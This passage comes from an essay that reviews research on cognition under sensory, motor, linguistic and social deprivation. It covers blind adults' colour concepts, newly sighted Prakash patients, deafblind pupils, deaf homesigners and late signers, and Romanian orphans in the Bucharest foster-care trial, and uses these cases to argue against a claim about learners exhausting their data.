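Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) later avoided this problem in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* by using objects that nobody could have described. They first asked about familiar things. The blind participants agreed less about which colour each thing was, but both groups said that two lemons are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and that two stop signs are likely to match because their colour has a purpose. The researchers then invented objects for an imaginary island. Blind and sighted people made nearly identical judgments, expecting natural things to share a colour and most manufactured things to vary. They could not have memorised the colours of invented objects, so they must have reasoned from a general idea of where colours come from.

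Bedny, the senior researcher, says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys this deeper understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts. Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021) notes that it is still unknown whether blind children reach this understanding at the same age as sighted children.

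In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind how many colours various manufactured objects probably have. Like sighted people, they said a fairy tale book would have more colours than an instruction manual, and fruit sweets more than painkillers. The blind participants' estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how useful it is for each object to be colourful (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.84 for sighted people). A sighted participant explained that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant gave a better explanation, saying that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

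Blind people's knowledge of colour still has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour to sort them into groups. They apparently didn't find it important. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early life share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Locke was right that they don't know what red looks like, but a person can evidently reason well about colour without knowing that.

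### The visual cortex without vision

The visual cortex of a person born blind never gets the input it evolved to process, but it responds when the person reads braille, listens to speech or does mental arithmetic. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* reports that, in people blind since early life, activity there follows the rhythm of speech.

Studies of people whose visual cortex was disrupted or damaged give evidence that this activity is useful, which brain scans alone can't show. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the visual cortex. The pulses caused people blind from early life to make mistakes reading braille, but hardly affected sighted people feeling raised letters. A few years later, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described an expert braille reader, blind from birth, who had strokes on both sides of her visual cortex.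 Afterwards she could still feel the dots but could no longer read them.

The cortex may not have changed its function as much as this suggests. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that such cases mostly reveal abilities the tissue already had, which vision normally masks. The rest of the brain's organisation also changes less than one might expect. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared 21 people born blind with sighted people and found the usual specialisation for living things in both groups. Knowledge of colour is an exception. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a scanning experiment in which similarities between colours were reflected in activity in the visual cortex of sighted people, but in language-related areas in blind people.

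Both accounts count against Caledonian2's image of a starved network that consumes itself. When this part of the brain never receives its normal input, it responds to other input, and the person can read.

### Seeing for the first time at ten

Project Prakash, which the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha founded in India, provides surgery for children with treatable blindness and studies how they learn to see. Many were born with dense cataracts. Studies of these children partly answer Molyneux's question, which is whether someone born blind who knows a cube and a sphere by touch could tell them apart just by looking if they gained sight.

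In 2011 Richard Held, who had run the experiments with kittens in a carousel, joined Sinha and colleagues in testing five newly treated patients. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* reports that they were between 8 and 17 years old and had had little or no eyesight before treatment. The researchers gave each patient a shape made from toy blocks, then asked which of two shapes matched it. The patients were nearly always right by touch alone and about 92 per cent right by sight alone. But when they felt the first shape and had to pick out its match by sight, they scored about 58 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Those who took the test again did much better within days, without any training.

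This suggests that the answer to Molyneux's question is no, but the philosopher John Schwenkler has objected that the patients may not have seen the shapes properly. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains that they could have matched two pictures by a simple feature such as the number of lines. If so, they failed to match touch to sight because their new sight was poor, not because people have to learn how the two senses correspond. Versace's chicks managed the transfer at once, but they had not spent years without sight.

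Newly sighted patients also have trouble telling where one object ends and another begins. Yuri Ostrovsky, Sinha and colleagues described a man who got his first useful glasses at 29. When he was shown overlapping shapes, he treated every area enclosed by lines as a separate object. He did much better if the shapes moved, and after about 18 months he could also tell still ones apart. Movement may have taught him which parts belong together, as it seems to do for Wood's chicks.

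Some of the damage lasts. Most patients never see fine detail, however long they practise. *Impact of Congenital Visual Impairment on Early-Life Exploration* cites a group of patients, aged 8 to 21, who reached faster in the year after surgery but still gripped differently from other people. Even a short early loss can matter. Chen and Monroy (2026), in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, report that people who had cataracts removed between two and six months of age later perceived faces atypically. Humans clearly have sensitive periods for vision, as cats do. But the Prakash patients could talk, reason and find their way around their villages before surgery.

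### Deafblind pupils and when they lost their senses

Blind people can hear, so they get language in the ordinary way, and language does much of the work in the experiments on colour. Deafblind people have neither speech nor visible signs. The best-known cases differ in how much sight and hearing the person had first:

| Person | Born | Loss of sight and hearing | Start of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
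| Laura Bridgman | December 1829 | Both at about two, from scarlet fever | October 1837, aged seven |
| Helen Keller | June 1880 | Both in February 1882, at 19 months | March 1887, aged six |
| Marie Heurtin | April 1885 | Reported deafblind from birth | March 1895, aged nine |
| Alexander Suvorov | 1953 | Sight at about three, hearing at about nine | 1964, aged eleven |

Bridgman's illness also took most of her smell and taste, so from then on she learned nearly everything by touch. Her teacher in Boston, Samuel Gridley Howe, stuck labels with raised letters on spoons, keys and other everyday things. At first she only matched labels to objects, which Howe thought was mere imitation. After some weeks she seemed to grasp that she could use the letters to tell someone what she was thinking, and she went on to read, write, do arithmetic and study geography. When she died at 59, the neurologist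 Henry Donaldson examined her brain and found that the cortex was thin in the regions for sight and hearing. She had plainly had a working mind for half a century despite this abnormal growth.

Keller went further. Anne Sullivan taught her by spelling words into her hand. After about a month, Sullivan spelled "water" into one of Keller's hands while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller understood that things have names. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote a dozen books.

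Neither woman is an example of a mind that never had rich data, which is what a test of the developmental claim requires. Nineteen months is long enough to learn to walk, recognise people and objects, and understand quite a lot of speech. Keller believed she had kept a version of the word "water" from before her illness. The two women do show that a child who has had a normal start can become highly intelligent with hardly anything but touch after that.

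Marie Heurtin is the more important case, if the reports about her are accurate. She came to a convent school at Larnay, near Poitiers, a few weeks before her tenth birthday. She had no language and often threw herself on the floor and screamed. Sister Sainte-Marguerite noticed that Heurtin was fond of a small pocketknife. The nun took it away, shaped the girl's hands into a sign for it, and gave it back once Heurtin made the sign herself. Heurtin went on to learn more signs, a finger alphabet, braille and writing, and her teachers explained ideas such as time and death to her.

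Most of what we know about her comes from Louis Arnould, a professor at Poitiers who admired the nuns. Nobody tested her sight and hearing as a baby, so we can't be sure she never had any. Nobody gave her an intelligence test either, and her ability to use signs, read and ask about death doesn't show that she was as able as Keller. I would still be surprised if a remnant of sight or hearing that her own family never noticed explained what she learned to do.

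Few modern cases could settle the question. Most people classed as deafblind have some sight or hearing, and the common causes of deafblindness from birth, such as rubella during pregnancy, often damage the brain as well.

### Shared activity at Zagorsk

In 1963 the psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov helped open a home for deafblind children at Zagorsk, near Moscow. He reported that some new arrivals hardly moved and showed no interest in anything. His method began with everyday needs. To teach a child to eat with a spoon, an adult held the child's hand around the spoon and guided the spoon to the child's mouth. As soon as the child began to push the spoon, the adult relaxed her grip, and she took over again only if the child stopped. The child's push became a message to the adult, and language developed from messages like this.

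Meshcheryakov and the philosopher Evald Ilyenkov held that deafblind children start with a brain but no human mind, and that the mind forms entirely through sharing activities and man-made objects with other people. Their best evidence was four pupils, including Suvorov, who earned psychology degrees at Moscow State University in 1977.

But none of the four was both deaf and blind from birth, as another Soviet philosopher, David Dubrovsky, pointed out in the late 1980s. Suvorov could hear until he was about nine, so he learned to speak in the ordinary way long before he came to Zagorsk. His degree is a remarkable achievement, but it isn't evidence either way on whether shared activity can create a mind from nothing.

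Keller's childhood is also a problem for Meshcheryakov's theory. Before Sullivan arrived, she had invented about sixty signs and had locked her mother in the pantry. Her family had shared its household activities with her all along, and Meshcheryakov could cite this in reply. But adults feed and dress every child who survives infancy, so if such care counts as shared activity, no child could be evidence against the theory.

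Alan Turing drew a more modest lesson in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed educating a machine like a child and said that its lack of legs and eyes need not be a great worry, since Keller's example shows that education can work given "communication in both directions between teacher and pupil". Heurtin would have been a better example, because Keller had 19 months of sight and hearing. But all of these pupils met Turing's requirement of two-way communication. The nun's sign, Howe's labels and the spoon at Zagorsk all worked because somebody responded to what the child did.

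### Thought without movement

Jean Piaget thought that action mattered more than any particular sense. According to Chen and Monroy's summary of his account, infants spend their first two years in a sensorimotor stage, building concepts by coordinating what they sense with what they do. A baby sucks, grasps, shakes and drops things, and gradually learns that objects exist apart from these actions. Later the child can imagine the actions without doing them, which Piaget saw as the start of thinking.

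Movement does help infants learn. Chen and Monroy describe an experiment that randomly assigned 30 six-month-olds who could not yet crawl to practise in a wheeled walker or to a control group. The babies who practised became better at telling an object from its mirror image. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the many findings that crawlers outperform babies who don't crawl.

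Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles, offers a test of Piaget's idea that thought grows out of action. If he was right, children who can barely act should have serious intellectual difficulties. Many children with the intermediate form of the disease can sit but never walk. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with various forms of it and found an average IQ of about 110, slightly above that of healthy children in the same study. James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer found that two-year-olds with the disease could search for hidden toys as well as healthy children. They did better in one hiding game, perhaps because moving an arm took so much effort that they thought first. Healthy toddlers improved at the same game when the researchers put weights on their wrists.

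More recent studies of the most severe form, in which untreated babies never sit, report delays in some children. Researchers don't know whether the cause is immobility, long periods on ventilators or the disease itself, which could affect the brain directly because the missing protein is also active there.

Children born with missing or malformed limbs show similar results. In the 1960s Thérèse Gouin-Décarie tested 22 Canadian children born with arms or legs malformed by the drug thalidomide, and most did about as well as other children their age at understanding that hidden objects still exist. Claire Kopp and Josephine Shaperman reported in 1973 on a boy with no arms or legs whose thinking was normal for a toddler. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan, whose brain was short of oxygen at birth, could control little more than his head and eyes. He typed with a pointer strapped to his forehead,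 published a book of poems and stories at 15, and later won the Whitbread Book of the Year.

A follower of Piaget can fairly reply that all these children acted on their surroundings. The limbless boy could roll and use his mouth, and a baby who can only cry still learns that crying brings somebody. But this reply gives up most of Piaget's theory, which held that children build the idea of an object by grasping, crawling and searching by hand. Children who can do none of these still acquire that idea. That leaves only the weaker claim that a mind needs some way of affecting what happens to it. A child who could neither move nor signal from birth would test that claim, but no one could find out what such a child had learned.

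### The senses that remained

Touch is the one sense that Bridgman, Keller and Heurtin all kept, but two patients with an impaired sense of touch had cognitive abilities like those of other people their age. Alexander Chesler, Carsten Bönnemann and colleagues described them in 2016. The patients, aged 9 and 19, had never had a working copy of the gene PIEZO2. They could not feel light touches on their palms or tell where their limbs were with their eyes shut, and they had learned to walk late. They could still feel pain and heat, but they lacked much of the sensation that Bridgman relied on.

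No single sense therefore seems necessary for general intelligence, and neither does the use of one's limbs. Caledonian2's developmental claim can hold only if any of these channels can replace another. When Keller felt along a table, her hand met the same edge each time, and the table moved when she pushed it. Touch thus gave her structured input that responded to her actions, though much less of it than sight provides. Every person in these cases had at least one such channel and someone determined to teach them language through it.

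## Deaf children who grow up without a language

Many children who are only deaf have had less access to language than the deafblind pupils did. They can see, move and play, and their families look after them, but nobody around them uses a language they can fully perceive. Researchers call this language deprivation.

Other deaf children have a full language from birth because their parents are deaf and sign to them. Sign languages such as American Sign Language (ASL) have their own vocabularies and grammars. About 5 per cent of deaf and hard-of-hearing children have deaf parents, according to *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families*. The other 95 per cent have hearing parents, few of whom ever sign fluently.

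Comparing deaf children of signing parents with deaf children who lack early language can separate the effects of hearing from those of language. If missing sound harms a child's thinking, both groups should do worse than hearing children. If missing language does the harm, only the children without early language should fall behind.

But the two groups of deaf children differ in other ways too. Deaf children of deaf parents have usually inherited their deafness, while the infections that deafen some children of hearing parents can also damage the brain. Deaf parents know how to get a deaf baby's attention, while hearing parents may not know at first that their baby is deaf.

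### Reasoning and executive function

Deaf people score close to average on intelligence tests that don't use words. In 1994 the psychologist Jeffery Braden pooled the results of several hundred samples and found an average non-verbal IQ just under 100, against about 85 on verbal tests. Deaf children of deaf parents scored slightly above the hearing average on non-verbal tests. Most people in these samples had some language, though, so the scores don't show how growing up without any affects intelligence.

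Deaf children without early language have more trouble with executive function, the ability to hold information in mind, switch between tasks and plan. *Nonverbal Executive Function is Mediated by Language* (Botting, Jones and colleagues, 2016) compared 108 deaf and 125 hearing eight-year-olds on non-verbal tests of these abilities. The deaf children did worse, even after the researchers adjusted for non-verbal intelligence and speed. Differences in language statistically accounted for differences in executive function, but not the other way round. This suggests that language affects executive function, though a statistical pattern like this can't prove it.

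*Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience* makes the comparison with signing families directly. In one test, children repeated a sequence of locations in reverse order. The deaf children as a group did worse than hearing children, but the low scores came from those who had not had sign language from birth. The native signers did about as well as hearing children, although there were only eight of them.

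Another possible explanation is the lack of sound rather than the lack of language. Chen and Monroy describe the "auditory scaffolding hypothesis", which holds that hearing teaches infants to process sequences because sounds arrive in a definite order. They cite evidence that deaf infants learn simple sequences of actions more slowly than hearing infants. But most deaf infants have hearing parents and usually lack language as well as sound, so either could explain the slower learning. The native signers are a better test because they have language without sound, and their scores count against the hypothesis, at least for executive function.

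Some reasoning does seem to suffer. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, a study of more than 600 deaf pupils, reports that early signing and the age pupils started at a signing school influenced how well they solved analogies. But the analogies were in ASL, so a pupil who signed poorly could fail them without being bad at reasoning.

### Learning a first language late

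Adults often learn a second language badly, so poor grammar in late signers might show only that they started late. In 1993 Rachel Mayberry tested this by asking 36 deaf adults to recall long, complex ASL sentences. Twenty-seven were born deaf and had learned ASL as their first language at various ages. The other nine had grown up hearing and speaking English, lost their hearing in late childhood and then learned ASL. These nine did better than the people born deaf who had begun ASL at the same age. An early language, even a spoken one, evidently helped them learn a signed one later.

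Learning a sign language early also helps deaf people learn a written language later. *The influence of language deprivation in early childhood on L2 processing* (Skotara, Salden and colleagues, 2012) cites work by Mayberry and Elizabeth Lock in which deaf people who had signed from early on did about as well with English grammar as hearing native speakers, while late signers did worse.

Age also matters in British Sign Language. *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* (Cormier, Schembri and colleagues, 2012) found that deaf adults judged grammar less accurately the later they had started signing, up to a starting age of about eight. Those who had started after that showed no further decline. They seemed to have learned English first, which may have helped them, as it helped Mayberry's nine.

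Learning a first language late can impair even very simple sentences. *Argument ordering in simple sentences* compares 478 descriptions of pictures by native signers and by people who first learned a language after early childhood. When late learners mentioned both who acted and what was acted on, each used their own sign order rather than a shared one. Grammar therefore has a sensitive period. Adults who missed it can still communicate, but they probably won't ever fully master grammar.

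### Implants and early signing

A cochlear implant converts sound into electrical signals and sends them to the auditory nerve. *Receptive Vocabulary Outcomes in Children with Cochlear Implants* reports that, among children with no other difficulties, all who got implants before 12 months of age understood at least as many words as expected for their age. Eight per cent of those who got them between 12 and 24 months fell below the expected range, compared with 52 per cent of those who got them after 25 months. The groups were small, and late diagnosis may partly explain the difference.

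Researchers disagree about whether parents should also sign. In 2017 Ann Geers and colleagues reported that children who were still signing two years after getting an implant had poorer speech, language and reading than children who had never signed. The team called this the most compelling support yet for relying on spoken language, according to The Hearing Review. Geers suggested that parents who sign a lot may not give a child enough listening practice, though the study did not focus on children with deaf parents (Education Week, 2017).

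But parents might keep signing because the implant isn't helping much, in which case poor speech would cause the signing. Gallaudet, a university for deaf students, also lists a reply that questions the study's data analysis. Medical Xpress' *Study recommends exposing deaf children to sign language* (2024) describes a study with the opposite result, in which signing before and after implantation helped children's speech and their memory for the sounds of words.

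Recent reviews have not settled the matter. Jarollahi, Fallahnezhad and Aslibeigi (2025), in *The Effect of Sign Language*, conclude that early signing shows promise but that its long-term effects need more research. The British Deaf Association (2025), which campaigns for sign language, admits that few studies of long-term outcomes record whether a child signed early. Morgan, Figueroa and de Diego-Lázaro (2026), in *Language and Cognitive Development in Deaf Children*, still treat the effects of deafness on language and thinking as debated. Both sides of this debate want deaf children to have a language early, but they disagree about which language and through which sense.

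### Counting without number words

Some deaf people reach adulthood without any conventional language and communicate with gestures they invented at home, known as homesign. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) studied four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, who had jobs and hearing friends. They did as well as their hearing siblings and friends on tests of mental rotation, which involve imagining how an object looks when turned. This is better evidence than Braden's averages that at least one kind of non-verbal reasoning can develop without a language.

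The researchers compared the homesigners with four hearing Spanish speakers who had no schooling and two deaf adults fluent in ASL. In one task, each person saw cards with different numbers of items and indicated how many there were. The homesigners held up the right number of fingers every time for one, two or three items. When they saw a larger set for only a second or two and had to estimate, they were right on 31 per cent of trials, about the same as the hearing group's 34 per cent. With unlimited time, both comparison groups counted and did well, but the homesigners reached only 44 per cent.

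The homesigners understood that each set has an exact number, but had no reliable way to find it. In one test, the experimenter put objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers and then stirred the objects, took one out or doubled them. When the number had not changed, the homesigners repeated her gesture on 97 per cent of trials. When it had changed, they never repeated it, and they adjusted their answer in the right direction 92.5 per cent of the time.

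They had the same trouble on tasks that did not require number gestures. When they had to match a set of objects or knocks with an equal set, they succeeded on 33 per cent of sets larger than three, compared with 91 and 94 per cent for the comparison groups. They did better when the objects stayed in view, because they matched a finger to each object. But they did not think to use their fingers to keep track of knocks on the fist, where doing so would have helped most.

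*Generating a Lexicon Without a Language Model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2013) found that homesigners remembered gestures for objects, actions and attributes as well as other people remembered words or signs.

Four people is a very small sample, and other work suggests that people may be able to grasp exact numbers without counting words. *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, which covers 30 deaf and 10 hearing people who did 11 counting and matching tasks, also suggests that living among people who count is not enough. But according to Columbia University's account of the project, some adults who could not recite a list of numbers could still judge large sets exactly in certain situations, which surprised the researchers.

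Deaf children who learn their first language late may struggle even with small numbers. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* describes deaf children who had trouble with quantities that infants can usually represent. The adult homesigners did better, possibly because they had spent many more years handling objects.

The exhaustion claim does not describe the homesigners well, because they had not used up their data. They had seen coins, prices and people counting for more than 20 years, which gave them the data they needed to work out counting, but they lacked a method that most children learn from other people.

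### Knowing that someone else is wrong

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. A school in Managua took in 25 deaf pupils in 1974, and by 1983 it had 251, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. The first pupils, whom researchers call the first cohort, arrived with separate homesigns and developed a shared system, which became Nicaraguan Sign Language. The second cohort, who arrived as young children from the mid-1980s, learned to sign from the first and made the language more complex.

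Two groups of deaf people from the same city had therefore grown up with languages at different stages of development. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, used this difference to study the understanding of false beliefs, which hearing children usually acquire by the age of four or five. In 2001 they tested eight first-cohort and ten second-cohort signers. Scientific American describes the task as a series of pictures in which a boy puts a toy under a bed and leaves the room, and then another boy moves the toy. Participants completed the series by choosing between a picture of the first boy looking where he had left the toy and one of him looking where it now was.

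Pyers and Senghas also asked the signers to describe videos of people who held mistaken beliefs. *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011) reports that only participants who used signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know", passed the picture task, and that all of them belonged to the second cohort. When the researchers returned two years later, many first-cohort adults had picked up such signs from younger people, and these adults could now pass. They already had decades of social experience, so experience alone can't explain why they improved when their language did. Their improvement is also evidence against a critical period for understanding mistaken beliefs.

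Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, also tested false belief understanding, this time in homesigners, with tasks that needed almost no language. Each participant chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies, and then discovered that the four were ceramic fakes. The participant then earned money for correctly predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. The right answer was the plate with four, because the newcomer didn't know those cookies were fake. A second task used a matchbox that secretly held a key.

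| Group | Passed the cookie task | Passed the matchbox task |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners, who knew the trick, always made the same mistake of predicting that the newcomer would choose as they themselves would. Their difficulty was specific to beliefs, since they succeeded when they had to work out what another person could see and when they had to remember what an out-of-date photograph showed.

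But half or more of the hearing speakers failed too, despite having a full language from birth. Schooling may also matter, or the tasks may have been harder than they look. The samples are also too small to be sure that the homesigners did worse. If each homesigner had the same 50% chance of passing the cookie task as the hearing speakers, all four would fail about one time in sixteen.

Larger studies of children support the link with language more strongly. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal compared native and late signers in two studies, with 100 and 39 participants, using pictures of thoughts to reduce the need for words. Late signers still did worse after the researchers controlled for grammar, spatial ability and executive function. However, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which a small group of native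 signers did no better than other deaf young adults on more advanced tasks.

These tests may also miss understanding that people can't yet express. Some toddlers look towards the right place before they can give the right answer. Tager-Flusberg expected the first-cohort adults to do the same, but noted that nobody had tested this.

### Languages without a model

Deaf children deprived of language can still create some of its structure themselves. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues studied deaf children whose hearing parents did not sign. The children strung gestures together in consistent orders that did not appear in their mothers' gestures. Abner, Namboodiripad and colleagues later studied four child homesigners, deaf children who communicate with gestures they invented, whose average age was about eight. All four built gestures from reusable parts, similar to the way languages mark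 singular and plural.

Homesign has limits. An English speaker can describe something rolling down a hill with separate words for the manner of movement, "roll", and its path, "down". *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that Turkish homesigners described about half of such events with one gesture that combined manner and path, and about 35 per cent with path alone. They seldom combined separate gestures for manner and path.

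Researchers showed Nicaraguan signers a cartoon of a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball and wobbles down a steep road. First-cohort signers mostly showed the wobbling and the descent in one movement, as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture. Later cohorts mostly used one sign for each, in sequence, splitting the movement into parts that they could reuse in other sentences. Kocab et al. (2019) describe this as the general pattern, in which each new group of children adds complexity that adults apparently do not acquire.

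The children had no finished language to copy, but they did have data to learn from. They had seen hearing people gesture all their lives, and once they met, each new sign became data for the other pupils. An isolated homesigner has no such community, because hearing relatives gesture only to the homesigner. The exhaustion claim assumes a fixed supply of data, but a group of learners who respond to one another can keep adding to it.

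### A boy called Simon

Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport studied a deaf boy they called Simon, whose only source of American Sign Language was his deaf parents. Both had learned it after age 15 and made many mistakes. *When learners surpass their models* (2004) compares Simon, at age seven, with his parents and with eight children of native signers. The test covered verbs of motion, which signers build from meaningful parts such as the hand's shape and movement.

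Simon signed much more consistently than his parents. On most parts of these verbs he did as well as the children of native signers. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, give some of the figures, in per cent:

| Form | The two parents | Parents' average | Simon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct handshape for a plane | 44 and 11 | 28 | 67 |
| Correct handshapes for secondary objects | 43 and 37 | 40 | 59 |
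| An incorrect handshape for a vehicle | 67 and 47 | 57 | 73 |

For movement and location, Simon's parents were right about 65 to 75 per cent of the time, and Simon was right about 20 percentage points more often. He used their frequent forms even more often than they did, whereas a child who merely copied them would have matched their averages. When their most common form was wrong, as with the vehicle sign, this made him wrong more consistently than they were.

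Mandelshtam and Komarova show how a simple learner can do this. Imagine a scale from 0 to *L*. Whenever the learner sees form A, it moves up one step, and whenever it sees form B, it moves down one, stopping at either end. It uses form A with a probability equal to its position divided by *L*. If the parents use A more than half the time, the learner drifts upwards and spends most of its time near the top. Let *q* be the fraction of the time the parents use A, and let *r* = *q*/(1 − *q*). In the long run, the learner will use A with probability

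*P* = 1 + (1/*L*) × [(*L* + 1)/(*r*^(*L*+1) − 1) − 1/(*r* − 1)].

For the vehicle sign, *q* is 0.57, so *r* is about 1.33. With *L* = 9, the formula gives *P* = 0.73, which is Simon's figure. This match is unimpressive because we can choose *L* to fit. But the same *L* also turns 70 per cent into 92 per cent, close to Simon's gain on movement and location.

The plane sign doesn't fit this version. With only two forms, a correct form that the parents use 28 per cent of the time would drop to about 7 per cent. The model can explain Simon's 67 per cent only if his parents made several different mistakes, each less common than the correct form.

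### Where the extra regularity came from

Simon's parents signed inconsistently, and he produced a more orderly language than theirs. This is a problem for the exhaustion claim if the claim means that a learner can only reproduce what it has received. But his data were not sparse, since he had watched his parents sign for seven years. He also didn't recover any information about ASL that their signing lacked, as the vehicle sign shows.

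A defender of Caledonian2 can reply that the extra regularity came from Simon's prior, a built-in tendency to expect a rule to have one form. Mandelshtam and Komarova say that their model needs no innate bias towards particular patterns in language. But they also describe a learner that uses each form in the proportion in which it sees it. Given the same parents, that learner would be exactly as inconsistent as they are. Since the data are identical, the difference must come from how the learners use them, so the step rule itself works as a prior in favour of consistency.

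Experiments with invented languages support the reply. Hudson Kam and Newport taught people miniature languages in which a grammatical word appeared unpredictably. Children tended to use the word more regularly than they had heard it, while adults tended to reproduce the inconsistency. *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (Austin, Schuler and colleagues, 2022) also describes this tendency in children. So the prior seems to be stronger in childhood, which may be why Simon's parents, who had started signing in their teens, never made their own signing regular.

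It is less clear how specific the prior is to language. *Examining Impoverished Input* takes Simon as evidence that children, but not adults, can turn what they see into formal grammatical features. Newport has suggested more modestly that children remember less of what they see than adults do, and therefore keep mostly the common patterns. The step model is closer to her view because it has no grammar built in.

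The reply is probably right about Simon, but it weakens the exhaustion claim. If the child's prior determines how much he learns from his parents' signing, the amount of data alone can't determine when he will stop learning. The prior also leads children to make mistakes by expecting rules where there are none, as when hearing children say "mouses".

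## Children raised in institutions or in isolation

Deaf children who grow up without a language usually have attentive families. The children in Romania's orphanages under Nicolae Ceaușescu could generally see and hear, but many spent their first years confined to cots, and the staff hardly ever talked to them. Their later test scores are the strongest evidence that early deprivation lowers general intelligence in people.

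Doctors have long suspected that institutions harm infants. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes René Spitz's account of "hospitalism", a syndrome in babies left on hospital wards without social stimulation. It also reports that children who leave institutions at an older age tend to have lower IQs. But adoptive parents may choose the liveliest and healthiest babies first, so the children who stayed longest might have had lower IQs anyway.

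### Names from a hat

To remove this problem, researchers have to decide at random which children leave. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only trial that has done this with foster care. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) reports that the team screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. The other 136 were between about 5 and 32 months old. The researchers drew the children's identifiers from a hat, keeping siblings together. Half went to foster families, and the other half received "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. For comparison, the team also recruited 72 children from Bucharest who had always lived with their biological families, according to *Stress sensitization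 among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*.

Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers set up their own network of 56 families. Social workers visited the foster parents and encouraged them to commit to the child. The children were almost two, on average, when they moved in.

The design was controversial because it left half of the children in institutions that the researchers believed were harmful. But the Romanian authorities remained free to move those children, and by age 18 all but 13 of the usual-care group had gone to live with a family.

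The researchers still compared the children by their original group assignment. This keeps the comparison fair, because a child's abilities or behaviour might affect whether he later moves. It also makes the benefit of family life look smaller than it is, since most of the usual-care group eventually spent time in families too.

Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*, reported the first results, up to the age of four and a half. Humphreys, King and colleagues, in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested the participants again at 18. The average scores, with the earlier ones taken from NEJM Clinician, were:

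| Age | Foster care | Usual care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 85.7 | 77.1 | 103.4 |
| 54 months | 81.0 | 73.3 | 109.3 |
| 18 years | 73.5 | 64.7 | 94.8 |

The researchers used a different test at each age, so we can compare the groups at any one age but can't compare scores across ages. At 18, they used a children's test because some participants had scored too low for an adult test to measure them properly.

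The foster-care group was about nine IQ points ahead at 18, nearly 14 years after the trial had ended. This is impressive because the IQ gains from early programmes often fade within a few years. But only 95 of the 136 children took part at that age. The estimate's standard error was about four points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points. When the researchers adjusted for the children's development before random assignment, the estimate fell to 7.3 points and was only just statistically significant.

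The gap between the institutionalised children and those from ordinary families is much larger, about 26 points, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of institutions. Parents who abandon a baby may be poorer or less healthy than those who don't, and their babies may have had a worse start in the womb. Humphreys and colleagues say that the children from ordinary families were not a control group. The random draw therefore shows that moving to a foster family raised IQ by several points, but an unknown share of the remaining gap comes from what happened before the children entered an institution.

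### Age at placement and the latest follow-up

If infancy contains a sensitive period for intelligence, the children who left institutions earliest should have gained most. At 42 months, those who had left by age two had improved more, but at 54 months this difference was no longer clear. At age 18, each month of delay was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower, but this result was only borderline significant. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combined IQ with growth and brain activity, and found that the advantage of leaving early shrank as the children got older and was too small to detect by age 16.

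The age at which a child moved to foster care was not randomly assigned, so comparisons by age are weaker than the main comparison. They also cover a narrow range of ages, since every child in the foster-care group had moved by 33 months. They would not reveal a sensitive period that ended at four or five years.

Staying with the same family seemed to matter more later on. By the last assessment, 37 of the 65 children in the foster-care group had left their original foster family. Those who had stayed did better as teenagers, although the two groups had been similar at the start. Losing a family may hold a child back, but foster parents may also find it harder to keep a child who is already struggling.

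The newest results concern everyday skills. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes work by Megan Hare and colleagues on 93 of the original participants, who were nearly 19 on average. Those assigned to foster care communicated, socialized and looked after themselves about as well as a typical 15-year-old, and those assigned to usual care about as well as a typical 12-year-old. Both groups were far behind the participants who had never lived in an institution.

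### Romanian children in British families

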